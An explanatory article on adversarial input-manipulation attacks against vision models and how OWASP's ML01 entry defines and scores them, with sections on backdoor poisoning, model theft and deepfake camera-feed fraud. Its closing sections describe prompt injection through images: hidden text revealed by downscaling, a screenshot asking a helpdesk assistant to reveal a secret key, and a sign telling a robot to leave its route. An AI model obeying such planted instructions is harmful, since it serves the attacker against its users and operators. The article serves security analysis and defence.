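# Input manipulation attacks on vision models and their place in the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10

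## What a vision model computes, and what OWASP publishes

An input manipulation attack changes the data a machine-learning model receives in order to make the model give a wrong answer. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, uses this term for the first entry, ML01:2023, in its draft list of ten security risks for machine-learning systems. Many researchers call the attack evasion, and they call an input crafted for it an adversarial example.

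Spam filters and malware detectors face input manipulation attacks too, but attackers have unusual freedom to alter a vision model's input. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and a person looking at it will not notice small changes to most of them.

### From the camera to the action

A perception system is a product that takes in camera images, runs one or more vision models on them and acts on the result. For example, a camera system might unlock the front door of an apartment building when a resident stands in front of it. The camera turns its sensor's readings into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Software crops and shrinks the grid to the size the model accepts, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. It usually also rescales the numbers, often to the range from 0 to 1. The model turns these numbers into one score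 per class, the system picks the class with the highest score, and ordinary program code releases the lock if that class is "resident".

An attacker can interfere at more than one of these points. Wearing a pair of printed glasses changes the scene, and that change must survive the lens, the lighting and the shrinking of the image. An attacker who can upload an image file skips the lens and changes the pixels directly. The effect of an attack also depends on what the product does with the model's output. A wrong label that opens the door in one product does not open it in another that also requires a key card. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of an online guide to AI security, sums this up as "The model is not the system." Findings about a model's security do not automatically hold for the product around it.

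### Scores, loss, gradient and decision boundary

Suppose the door camera's model has three classes: "stranger", "resident" and "nobody". A stranger stands outside, and the model computes the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. Scores can be any number, so most classifiers convert them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the score of class i and k is the number of classes. The three scores become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their ranking stays the same. These are probabilities only in the sense that they add up to 1, since a model can give 0.99 to a wrong answer.

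The loss measures how wrong the model is on an image whose right answer is known. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class y:

L = −log p_y

For the stranger at the door, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. If the model gave "stranger" a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss over a large collection of labelled images.

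Once training ends the weights stay fixed, but the loss still depends on the pixels. The gradient gives, for each input value, how fast the loss grows as that value rises:

gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ

If the loss gradient with respect to one pixel value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Backpropagation can compute gradients with respect to both the pixels and the weights. Developers use the weight gradients to lower the loss, but an attacker can use the pixel gradients to raise it.

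The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their scores tie for the highest:

z_stranger(x) = z_resident(x)

The door opens when an image crosses the decision boundary from "stranger" to "resident". In the example, the "stranger" score starts 1.0 above the "resident" score. If the attacker alters the picture so that "stranger" drops to 1.4 and "resident" climbs to 1.6, their probabilities become 0.41 and 0.49, the loss rises to 0.90, and the lock releases. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation. In the classic case it is so small that the two pictures look identical to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) expresses this as a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original x and the adversarial example x̃. Other attacks use a large, visible change, such as a printed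 sticker.

The door camera's model is a classifier, which assigns one label to the whole image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each around one object, with a class and score for each box. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text. All three compute scores from pixels, so the notions above apply to each, but their errors differ. A detector may miss a pedestrian, and a vision-language model may describe a scene that is not there.

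### The discoveries of 2013

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces work on deceiving classifiers back to research on email spam filters, where spammers rewrote messages until they got through. It credits two groups with independently finding that image classifiers have the same weakness.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* in 2013 (the open copy dates from 2017). "Test time" means that training is over and the attacker can alter only the model's input. For their image demonstration, they used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 grey values, and a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that weights each pixel and adds up the results. They followed the gradient to alter a "3" in small steps until the classifier classified it as a "7", though it only weakly resembled one.

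In the main experiment by Biggio and colleagues, classifiers counted keywords to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get past the linear classifier almost every time. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, in large part because the attack was weak. Their gradient was close to zero over wide regions, so the search stalled. It succeeded when they added a term that pulled the altered files towards typical harmless ones.

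In December of the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned to deep networks for images and coined the name "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest perturbation r that would move an image x to a label l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the classifier and every pixel of x + r must stay within the permitted range. Against AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, they produced altered photographs that looked unchanged and that the network labelled "ostrich" without exception. Over 64 examples the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

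The size of a perturbation explains little of its effect on a classifier. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read them, but the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Images that fool the model are rare among those close to a given photograph, so random sampling seldom finds one, but a search that uses the model's own gradient does so reliably.

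They also tested examples made for one model on other models. The share that fooled a second digit classifier ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. The highest figure came from two linear models that differed only in a training setting. The models were all small networks or simple classifiers, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models, but the results did show that an attacker may not need access to the target model.

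### Three questions about the attacker

Whether an attacker can fool a model depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. Biggio and colleagues call these the adversary's capability, knowledge and goal.

An attack's definition has to limit what the attacker may change. For the PDF files, the attacker could only add keywords, up to a maximum number. For an image, the attacker might be allowed to change every pixel by a tiny amount, a small region by any amount, or only the clothes of the person in front of the camera. Without a limit, asking whether an attack can succeed is pointless, because an attacker who may replace a picture of a stranger with a picture of a resident will always get in.

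Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. Those who know the most have its architecture and weights and can compute its gradient. Those who know the least can only submit images and see the output, or cannot even do that. In between, an attacker may know part of the training data or the type of model. The PDF experiment included an attacker who had never seen the trained classifier but had 100 sample files, labelled by querying it. That attacker trained a surrogate model to stand in for the target, attacked the surrogate, and did only slightly worse than an attacker with full knowledge.

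The PDF classifier had two classes, so the attacker had only one wrong answer to aim for. If a classifier has a thousand classes, the attacker can aim for any wrong answer or for a particular one, such as "ostrich".

Biggio and colleagues wrote the attack in a form that has a place for each answer:

minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function ĝ represents the attacker's goal, which is to lower a score, here the one for "malicious". The hat reflects the attacker's knowledge, since an attacker with the real model uses its score g, while anyone else uses an estimate from a surrogate. The constraint represents the attacker's capability by limiting the altered sample x to within a distance d_max of the original x⁰.

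Each answer can vary independently of the others. "White-box" describes the attacker's knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, and "untargeted" describes the goal of causing any wrong answer, so one attack can be both. The ostrich experiment was white-box and targeted, but the researchers could have used the same access for an untargeted attack.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises developers to record the threat model, data, model version and configuration with every test result, because a change in any of them can alter the outcome.

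### OWASP and its lists

OWASP began in December 2001 and became a US nonprofit in 2004. Volunteers do nearly all of its work, and anyone can use its documents, tools and standards for free. Its best-known publication is the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks in web applications. The list dates from 2003, and the current edition is from 2025.

OWASP calls its web list primarily an awareness document, though companies have long treated it as a standard to comply with. For anyone who wants to code or test against the list, OWASP describes it as "the bare minimum and just a starting point". No tool can test for some of the risks it includes, such as insecure design, and OWASP discourages vendors from claiming full coverage. For verification, OWASP refers readers to the Application Security Verification Standard, a separate catalogue of testable requirements.

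OWASP's AI work is similarly split between lists and fuller guidance, and now spans several projects. One of these, the Machine Learning Security Top 10, contains ML01:2023. Release 0.3 (OWASP, 2023) lists Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer as lead authors. Its ten entries run from input manipulation through data poisoning and model theft to model poisoning. OWASP addresses the list to developers, machine-learning engineers and application security experts, and still marks it as a draft that changes often.

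Van der Veer also founded the AI Exchange, in 2022. It is a continuously updated guide of more than 300 pages to threats and countermeasures for every kind of AI, and its contributors have supplied text for international standards and standards under the EU's AI Act. The Exchange describes its breadth as an advantage over a top 10, "which is more for awareness". It uses different terms from the Machine Learning list. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* has no heading for input manipulation and treats evasion separately from prompt injection, which uses crafted instructions to steer a generative model. The Exchange's summary of OWASP's main AI initiatives omits the Machine Learning Top 10, which OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists as one of many overviews of AI threats. The Exchange contains OWASP's fullest treatment of misled vision models.

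The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes a separate list for large language models, the LLM Top 10. It announced the latest edition in September 2026 and reported that its contributors had checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). This list is also deliberately incomplete. It covers applications built on language models, so a plain image classifier or object detector falls outside it.

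OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is the AI counterpart of its older verification standard for web applications. Version 1.0, the latest stable release, contains 191 testable requirements in twelve chapters, and chapter 11 covers adversarial robustness. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, level 2 suits most production systems, and level 3 is for cases such as safety-critical AI, where the developer must account for sophisticated attackers.

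## Input manipulation as OWASP defines and scores it

The ML01:2023 entry takes up less than two pages of OWASP's draft. It has a short description, three ways to prevent the attack, a table of risk scores, two example scenarios and an empty references section.

### The definition and the state of the draft

OWASP describes input manipulation attacks as an umbrella term that includes adversarial attacks, in which "an attacker deliberately alters input data to mislead the model". This definition covers only adversarial attacks, but OWASP names no other attack under the umbrella term, and the draft's glossary has no definitions. The only workable reading is to apply the definition to the whole entry. An attack then requires an attacker, an intention to mislead and a change to the input. The change may be tiny or obvious, and the input need not be an image.

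The umbrella wording came with a change of name from "Adversarial Attack", OWASP's original title for the entry. In February 2023 Rob van der Veer reviewed the list, and Shain Singh, writing as shsingh, relayed his comments in *fix*, an item in the project's public issue tracker. Van der Veer pointed out that researchers also use "adversarial" for data poisoning and model extraction, and suggested "input manipulation" to avoid confusion. Security Boulevard's article *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) still used the old name that August.

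OWASP acted on only part of the review. For example, van der Veer objected to the advice in ML04, an entry about finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. OWASP recommended a smaller training set, which usually makes a model memorise its data more. Release 0.3 still contains that advice.

The list has hardly changed since 2023. Sagar Bhure and Singh contributed the first version, and release 0.3 appears to be the latest. OWASP (2023) last edited the project's wiki on 24 August 2023. In November 2025 OWASP still classed the project as an "Incubator", its label for early-stage projects. In July 2026 OWASP still described the work on its documentation page as a draft "being modified frequently". Yet a Japanese translation of OWASP's project page, online in May 2026, has the same ten entries with the same 2023 numbers. Over the same period, the OWASP GenAI Security Project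 published 2025 and 2026 editions of its list for language models.

Others still refer to the draft. *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, a page in the AI governance framework of the finance-industry foundation FINOS, describes it as "the ten most critical security risks for machine learning systems". The page links to four of the entries, but not ML01.

### A cat, a dog and a network

In the image scenario, a deep learning model sorts pictures into categories such as cats and dogs. An attacker makes small, carefully crafted changes to a picture of a cat, and the model classifies it as a dog. According to OWASP, once the model is deployed, the attacker can use the picture to get past security measures or harm the system.

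OWASP does not explain how the error leads to harm. A model that tells cats from dogs does not usually protect anything, and OWASP does not describe a product that acts on the label. It also does not specify whether the attacker uploads the picture as a file or holds a printed copy in front of a camera.

In the network scenario, a model monitors traffic for intrusions. The attacker crafts packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, so that the model fails to flag them. OWASP mentions changes to the source address, the destination address and the content, such as hiding the source address by relaying traffic through a proxy server, or encrypting the content. An attacker who succeeds may steal data or compromise the system.

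Proxies and encryption predate the machine-learning attacks of 2013 and also hinder detectors that use hand-written rules. An attacker can use both without knowing anything about the model. They fit OWASP's broad definition but have little in common with a search for the smallest perturbation that makes a model label a photograph "ostrich". The attacker in this scenario must also keep the packets working, since changing the destination address, for example, would send a packet to a different machine. Biggio and colleagues faced a similar restriction with PDF files. The cat picture has no such restriction, because a photograph with altered pixels still opens as a photograph.

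OWASP lists the same three preventions for both scenarios: adversarial training (training the model on adversarial examples), robust models, and input validation (checking inputs for anomalies and rejecting suspicious ones). The first two overlap, since OWASP's example of a robust model is one that has undergone adversarial training.

### What the scores mean

OWASP's risk table has three columns, "Threat Agents/Attack Vectors", "Security Weakness" and "Impact", with five scores spread over them. The first column holds exploitability and two scores called "ML Application Specific" and "ML Operations Specific". Detectability stands under security weakness, and a score called "Technical" stands under impact. Here are the scores for ML01 and four other entries:

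| Entry | Exploitability | Application-specific | Operations-specific | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | 5 (easy) | 4 | 3 | 3 (moderate) | 5 (difficult) |
| ML02 Data poisoning | 3 (moderate) | 4 | 3 | 2 (difficult) | 4 (moderate) |
| ML05 Model theft | 4 (moderate) | 4 | 3 | 3 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| ML06 Supply chain | 5 (easy) | 5 | 3 | 5 (easy) | 4 (moderate) |
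| ML07 Transfer learning | 5 (easy) | 4 | 3 | 1 (difficult) | 5 (difficult) |

OWASP gives ML01 an "Impact" score of 5 because the attack "requires technical knowledge of deep learning and image processing techniques". This reason describes the attacker's skill, but an impact score should rate the damage. The table thus rates the attack as both easy and difficult. It contains no number for the damage, which OWASP describes only in words, as a misclassification that leads to a security bypass or harm to the system.

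The two ratings are compatible if Exploitability means how reliably a skilled attacker succeeds and "Technical" means how much skill that takes. The ostrich experiment fits this reading because it worked on every picture but required the network's weights and a purpose-built search. Even so, a 5 for skill looks too high for some attackers today. Free toolkits such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contain ready-made attacks, so an attacker who has the model's weights no longer has to devise the search.

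OWASP defines none of the five scores, and it interprets them differently from entry to entry. It justifies an application-specific score of 4 in ML07 by the harm the attack can do, and in ML08, on model skewing, by the attacker's understanding of the project. Both entries also repeat the contradiction in ML01 by combining "easy" exploitability with a "difficult" technical score.

The direction of the scale changes too. A 5 means "easy" for exploitability and detectability but "difficult" for the technical score. Adding up the scores in a row would be meaningless, because high exploitability is bad for a defender while high detectability is good. Some scores also conflict with the surrounding text. For example, supply-chain attacks get a 5 for detectability, although OWASP warns in the scenario below the table that such an attack can go unnoticed for a long time.

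The scores also don't account for input manipulation's first place. Five other entries also score 5 for exploitability. Data poisoning ranks second despite having the lowest exploitability score of the ten, and supply-chain attacks rank sixth despite equalling or exceeding input manipulation on all three scores in the first column. OWASP gives no formula for turning the scores into a ranking. The number in "ML01" is therefore weak evidence that input manipulation is the greatest risk to any particular system.

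In a note under each table, OWASP describes the table as "only a sample" based on the scenario below it and says the actual risk depends on the circumstances of each system. ML01 has two scenarios, but its table mentions only images, so the scores apply to the scenario with the cat and the dog. A 5 for knowledge of deep learning would hardly fit the attacker in the network scenario, who needs only a proxy server.

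### The attacker's knowledge and goal

OWASP describes the attacker in ML01 as someone with knowledge of deep learning and image processing. This expertise does not determine whether the attacker has access to the target model's weights, which even a novice can download if they are public. The entry does not use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" or otherwise distinguish attackers by their access.

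shsingh recorded that Van der Veer asked during the review whether black-box input manipulation should have its own entry or share one with other input manipulation attacks. OWASP kept a single entry and did not mention the distinction in it. By contrast, a 2025 snapshot of Van der Veer's AI Exchange, also an OWASP guide, had separate sections for "open-box" and "closed-box" evasion, its terms at the time for white-box and black-box attacks.

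The omission undermines the scores, because one exploitability score and one detectability score cannot be right both for attackers who have the model, or a similar one, and for attackers who don't. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that attackers with such a model can prepare their inputs efficiently and without anyone noticing. Attackers who have to try out inputs on the running product need more time, and the operator can notice their attempts.

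ML01 also does not specify whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. The image scenario fits either goal if the model's only classes are cat and dog. With more classes, a targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so the two could deserve different scores.

### Scoring one system against one attacker

The chart is only a sample, so developers have to assess the risk to their own system. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a method for doing this. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it and about one specific attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Software then gives each attack on a fixed list a risk score from 0 to 10, based on feasibility, success rate and impact.

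Feasibility measures how well the attacker's situation meets the requirements of the attack. FRAME gives each requirement, such as being able to see the model's output, a value between 0 and 1, then multiplies these values. A single requirement that the attacker barely meets therefore makes the product low. FRAME calculates feasibility separately for digital attacks, which alter the data, and physical attacks, which alter the scene. It then converts the results to a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

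The success rate comes from published experiments. FRAME multiplies it by feasibility to get the likelihood of a successful attack, again separately for digital and physical attacks, and then combines the two:

L_digital = F_digital × R_digital

L_physical = F_physical × R_physical

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

Here F is feasibility, R is the success rate and L is the likelihood. The risk score S also takes account of the impact I:

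S = min(10 × L × I, 10)

In the door camera example, with made-up numbers, a stranger can wear printed glasses (F = 0.6, R = 0.5) but has almost no chance of altering the image data (F = 0.1, R = 0.9). The likelihoods are 0.30 and 0.09, which combine to about 0.36. If opening the door to a stranger has an impact of 0.8, the risk score is 2.9. If the landlord then lets visitors upload a photograph from their phones, digital feasibility rises to 0.6 and the score rises to 5.4, even though the model has not changed.

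The published formula for impact seems to contain a mistake. Shapira and colleagues give it as

I = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

where each s is the severity of one kind of damage. This product shrinks as the damage grows, although the researchers write that the impact score should rise. Subtracting the product from 1 would give the behaviour they describe.

The success rates also have weaknesses. ChatGPT-4o extracted them from papers published since 2010, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. If no record matches the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses looser matches and gives them less weight. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the dataset, so vision models are comparatively well covered. But researchers choose their own test conditions and have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that failed, so the rates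 probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against a finished product.

### Six systems and their risks

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in real use, including an email malware filter, a satellite communication system and a model that ranks images by quality. They describe one in detail, a model that scores product reviews for an online shop. The shop displays reviews in order of score, and the attacker can pose as a buyer and submit reviews.

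Two forms of evasion had the highest risk scores. In the first, which scored 5.984, an attacker submits variations of a review and watches which ones appear higher on the page. In the second, which scored 5.593, an attacker trains a surrogate model on existing reviews and uses it to craft new ones. Attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scored 2.682.

All five are black-box attacks. FRAME sets the score of every white-box attack to zero if the attacker can see only the model's decisions. Assessing the threat from an employee with a copy of the weights would require a new questionnaire and might produce a very different ranking. In OWASP's table, exploitability would be 5 for both attackers.

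The rankings differed between systems. In the malware filter, attacks on privacy ranked unusually high because emails are sensitive and the operator is legally required to protect them. But evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions was among the top threats in nearly every system. This gives some support to OWASP's decision to put input manipulation first, though six systems are a small sample and most of them do not process images.

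The researchers also recalculated the shop's risks as if it had used adversarial training. They multiplied the two evasion scores by 0.3, the attack success rate they took from studies of models with this defence. The scores fell to 1.795 and 1.678, and slowing the system down became the greatest risk.

This calculation probably overstates the defence's benefit. The original score already includes the attack's success rate before the defence, so multiplying that score by the new rate without first dividing out the old one counts success twice. If the leading attack had originally succeeded 60% of the time and only its digital form mattered, a drop to 30% would halve its score to about 2.99, and it would still rank first.

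Scores from different systems are also hard to compare. FRAME rescales feasibility within each system so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1, even if every attack on that system is hard to carry out. A 6 for one product may therefore not represent the same risk as a 6 for another. Within one system, the ranking of attacks is more informative than their scores.

The system owners largely agreed with the rankings, and three experts gave them an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, the experts had seen FRAME's results before scoring them, and they agreed on their scores in a joint discussion. Shapira and colleagues did not compare the rankings with records of real attacks. The experts also pointed out that the questionnaire does not ask how many queries an attack needs, even though monitoring might catch an attacker who sends many.

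## Where input manipulation ends and other attacks begin

OWASP's definition of ML01 covers any deliberate change to a model's input that misleads the model. But an attacker can cause the same wrong answer by interfering with another part of the system, and OWASP gives several of those attacks their own entries. It helps to distinguish them by what the attacker alters and when.

### What the attacker alters, and when

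An attacker can interfere with the training data, the stored weights, the input or the output. The table applies the definitions in OWASP's draft to the door camera.

| Entry | What the attacker does | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | Alters the input | In use | A stranger wears printed glasses that make the model answer "resident" |
| ML02 Data poisoning | Alters the training data | Before or during training | A stranger slips photos of themselves, labelled "resident", into the training set |
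| ML05 Model theft | Gains access to the model's parameters | Whenever someone stores or runs the model | A visitor copies the weights from the device |
| ML07 Transfer learning attack | Corrupts a model that others build on | Before the victim's own training | A stranger publishes a doctored face model, and the camera's maker adapts it |
| ML09 Output integrity attack | Alters the model's output | After the model has answered | A stranger changes "stranger" to "resident" on its way to the lock |
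| ML10 Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters | During or after training | A stranger overwrites the weights on the device |

In every row except model theft, the door opens for a stranger. The landlord cannot tell from the open door which attack took place, but other evidence can narrow it down. If the camera saves its images, the maker can run the stranger's image through an archived copy of the model. If the copy also outputs "resident", the cause lies in the image or in the training. If it outputs "stranger", someone changed the weights on the device or the message to the lock.

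In an output integrity attack, the model produces a correct answer and the attacker changes it afterwards. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker alters the diagnoses that a hospital's model has produced. OWASP recommends digital signatures and secure connections as defenses. Training the model on adversarial examples would not help, because the model's original answers were correct.

OWASP's poisoning entries overlap. ML02 covers attacks on the training data, and ML10 covers attacks on the model's parameters. But in OWASP's ML10 scenario, where a bank's model reads a "5" on a cheque as a "2", the attacker may either change the parameters directly or alter the training images, which OWASP defines as data poisoning.

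Transfer learning attacks (ML07) can also be confused with transfer attacks. In transfer learning, developers take a model trained for one task and train it further for another. A transfer learning attack corrupts the model they start from. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on a surrogate model and then submits it to the target model. This belongs to ML01 because it leaves the target model unchanged.

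At least one of OWASP's scenarios seems to be under the wrong category. ML03 covers model inversion, or reverse-engineering a model to extract information from it. In its second scenario, an advertiser trains a bot detector and uses it to make automated visitors look human to an advertising platform's detector. The advertiser wants to mislead the platform's model, so this is input manipulation and closely resembles a transfer attack.

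An attacker can also craft an input to make a model consume far more energy or respond much more slowly, rather than to mislead it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these energy-latency attacks and classes them as attacks on availability. It classes evasion as an attack on integrity, because evasion makes the system give wrong answers. By contrast, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US nonprofit, includes inputs that maximise energy consumption in its definition of adversarial data. Under ML01, such an input counts as input manipulation only if it also misleads the model.

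### A trigger planted in training

Suppose an attacker adds photos of people wearing a particular pair of earrings to the door camera's training set, all labelled "resident". The trained model works normally until someone wearing those earrings comes to the door, and then it classifies that person as a resident. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the earrings its trigger.

As Vassilev and colleagues recount, Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor poisoning in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels, so that the classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label. Wenger and colleagues later poisoned face recognition systems using real objects as triggers, including sunglasses and earrings.

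The first step of the attack, planting the backdoor, is data poisoning (ML02) if the attacker does it through the training data, model poisoning (ML10) if the attacker edits the weights, and a transfer learning attack (ML07) if the backdoor arrives in a model that the developer adapts. The second step, wearing the earrings to the door, also meets the definition of ML01 because it deliberately changes the input to mislead the model.

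Other frameworks divide the attack differently:

- Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as poisoning. They describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.
- The OWASP AI Exchange lists the use of the trigger as a kind of evasion, "evasion after data poisoning", but notes that the weakness is not a natural property of the model.
- MITRE has one technique for poisoning the model and another for inserting the trigger into an input.

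Poisoning is the more useful main label for defenders because the remedy is to fix the training data or the model. Limiting queries, for example, does little against an attacker who already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search for a weakness, so the AI Exchange leaves query limits out of its recommended controls for this case.

But an investigator who has only the model and a photograph of the earrings may be unable to tell a planted trigger from an accidental weakness. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Records of where the training data came from could help settle the question.

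### A stolen model used to build adversarial examples

Suppose an employee of the camera's maker copies the model's weights, uses them to design a pair of glasses on a home computer, and wears the glasses to get through the door. Copying the weights is model theft (ML05), and wearing the glasses is input manipulation (ML01). The copying would be model theft even if the employee never attacked a door. In OWASP's scenario, the thief works for a competitor that simply wants to use the model. Vassilev and colleagues also separate the two acts, classing model extraction as a breach of privacy and evasion as a breach of integrity.

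The AI Exchange lists a stolen copy of the target as a possible surrogate model, and so treats this case as a transfer attack. The attack is white-box in terms of the attacker's knowledge, however, because the thief has the target model itself. Inputs that fool the copy will also fool the product as long as it still runs the stolen version.

An attacker can also copy a model without seeing its weights. MITRE describes attackers who query a model repeatedly and use its answers as labels to train a model that behaves similarly. This does not strictly meet OWASP's definition of model theft, because the copy has its own parameters and the attacker never accessed the original's. But OWASP's scenario is looser than its definition, and in it the attacker recreates the model. Adversarial examples built on such a copy are transfer attacks in the full sense, and they may fail on the target.

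Attackers with a copy of the model can prepare their inputs unnoticed, so the AI Exchange recommends protecting the model from theft as a defence against evasion too, unless the model is already public.

### A video in place of the camera's images

In the best-known criminal case in this area, attackers replaced a camera feed. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, describes how they generated a video to impersonate a victim and used a virtual camera app to send it to a face recognition service that verified users of a tax system. The service accepted the video, and the attackers sent invoices through the tax system in the victim's name.

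According to PromptRiskDB, two people in China began the scheme in 2018, set up a fake shell company and fraudulently collected $77 million. The record is dated 2020, but the attack apparently began earlier. The case matches a 2020 prosecution over fake tax invoices created since 2018, which Wang (2023) lists in *The Living Dead*, a talk on hacking mobile face recognition. A MITRE (2023) fact sheet puts the losses at over $77 million, but that figure comes from the same case study, so it does not independently confirm the amount.

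MITRE classes the case as evasion of an AI model. Its July 2026 wording explicitly includes deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or audio that pass for real) when they fool a model that expects authentic data. The case also fits ML01, since the attackers replaced the model's input to mislead it. If they had left the video feed alone and changed the service's verdict from "no match" to "match", the case would have been an output integrity attack (ML09).

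The case is still very different from OWASP's example of a cat image with a few altered pixels. A model that compares faces may have answered correctly, because the video was made to show the victim's face. The system failed to detect that no living person was in front of the camera. To fix this, the product needs to check that the images come from its camera. Adversarial training against small perturbations would not help.

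Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" just as broadly. In the second half of 2020, the identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images or videos of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues count all of this as evasion, although a person in a mask needs no knowledge of the model.

Replacing the feed does not require much expertise either. Wang found criminals selling video tutorials and software for $300, and a specially prepared device for $250. Someone who buys these tools is very unlike the skilled attacker described in ML01.

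The method still works against some products. iProov (2025), which sells identity verification and so has a commercial interest in the threat, reported that its own testers had streamed a deepfake into a financial app and passed the app's check for a live person. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes the attack as replacing the live feed in software and bypassing the physical camera. MITRE has added the case to ATLAS.

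### A scratched lens

A scratch on the door camera's lens can also make the model mistake a stranger for a resident. If a cleaner scratched it by accident, ML01 does not apply, because OWASP's definition of input manipulation requires a deliberate act. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. OWASP plans to cover some non-adversarial matters elsewhere in its list, such as security hygiene in running machine-learning systems.

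The same scratch becomes input manipulation if someone makes it to mislead the model. A vandal who scratches the lens until the camera shows nothing useful aims to disable the system, which is an attack on availability. It may not be possible to tell from the images alone which of these happened. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that some anomalous inputs are harmless and some malicious inputs look normal, so an anomaly detector cannot establish intent.

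Developers need separate tests for accidents and attacks. A model that handles a thousand random scratches may still fail on one that an attacker has chosen carefully, just as a model that handles random noise may fail on a crafted perturbation.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Like the door camera, many products shrink an image before passing it to the model. Shrinking discards detail, and an attacker who knows how the software shrinks images can prepare one that looks harmless at full size but shows something else when small. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this against AI assistants. The user saw an ordinary picture, but the smaller version that reached the model contained readable instructions for it.

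The AI Exchange classifies an attack as evasion if the attacker supplies manipulated data and as prompt injection if the attacker supplies instructions. The Trail of Bits attack is prompt injection, because the model correctly reads the text in the image it receives and then follows it. The attack also seems to fit the broad wording of ML01, since the attacker has altered an input to influence the model.

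An attack's classification depends on its payload, even when the delivery is the same. Suppose the shrunken image showed a resident's face instead of text, and the door camera's classifier opened the door. The image would contain no instruction, so this would be evasion and belong to ML01. In both versions, the product has the same flaw, which is that the person sees a different picture from the one the model receives. Showing users the model's version would expose the trick if someone looks at it.

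An image can carry a prompt injection without being shrunk. The AI Exchange gives the example of a helpdesk assistant that reads screenshots. An attacker uploads a screenshot containing an instruction to reveal a secret key, written in small, faint text. The Exchange calls this direct prompt injection because the attacker supplies the image. The injection is indirect if an application automatically takes in an image that someone else prepared, such as a product photo from a website.

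Another of the Exchange's examples is much closer to a classic adversarial example. An attacker uses gradients to adjust the pixels of a harmless-looking product photo, which contains no readable text, so that it steers the model towards toxic language. The method is the same as for an adversarial example, but the Exchange files the attack under prompt injection because the pixels work like an instruction. The ML01 definition would cover it too. The boundary here depends entirely on the effect. An altered photo is evasion if it makes the model describe a cat as a dog, and prompt injection if it makes the model pursue the attacker's task.

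### A sign with instructions for the model

Suppose a delivery robot uses a vision-language model to interpret its camera images, and someone holds up a sign telling it to leave its route. If the robot obeys, this is indirect prompt injection by the AI Exchange's definition, because the instruction came from the robot's surroundings. The sign can be plain text that any passer-by can read, with no hidden pattern. An image classifier that only chooses between "stranger", "resident" and "nobody" cannot follow such an instruction.

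The Machine Learning Top 10 has no entry for prompt injection. OWASP covers it as LLM01 in a separate list for language models. A developer who checks a robot only against the Machine Learning list could miss the threat.

Misleading text can supply false data or give an instruction. If the stranger at the door wears a badge that reads "resident" and a vision-language model treats the stranger as a resident, the attack is evasion, which fits ML01. If the badge reads "open the door" and the model follows that instruction, the attack is prompt injection. A badge reading "this resident has permission to enter" would be harder to classify because it makes a false claim and also suggests an action.

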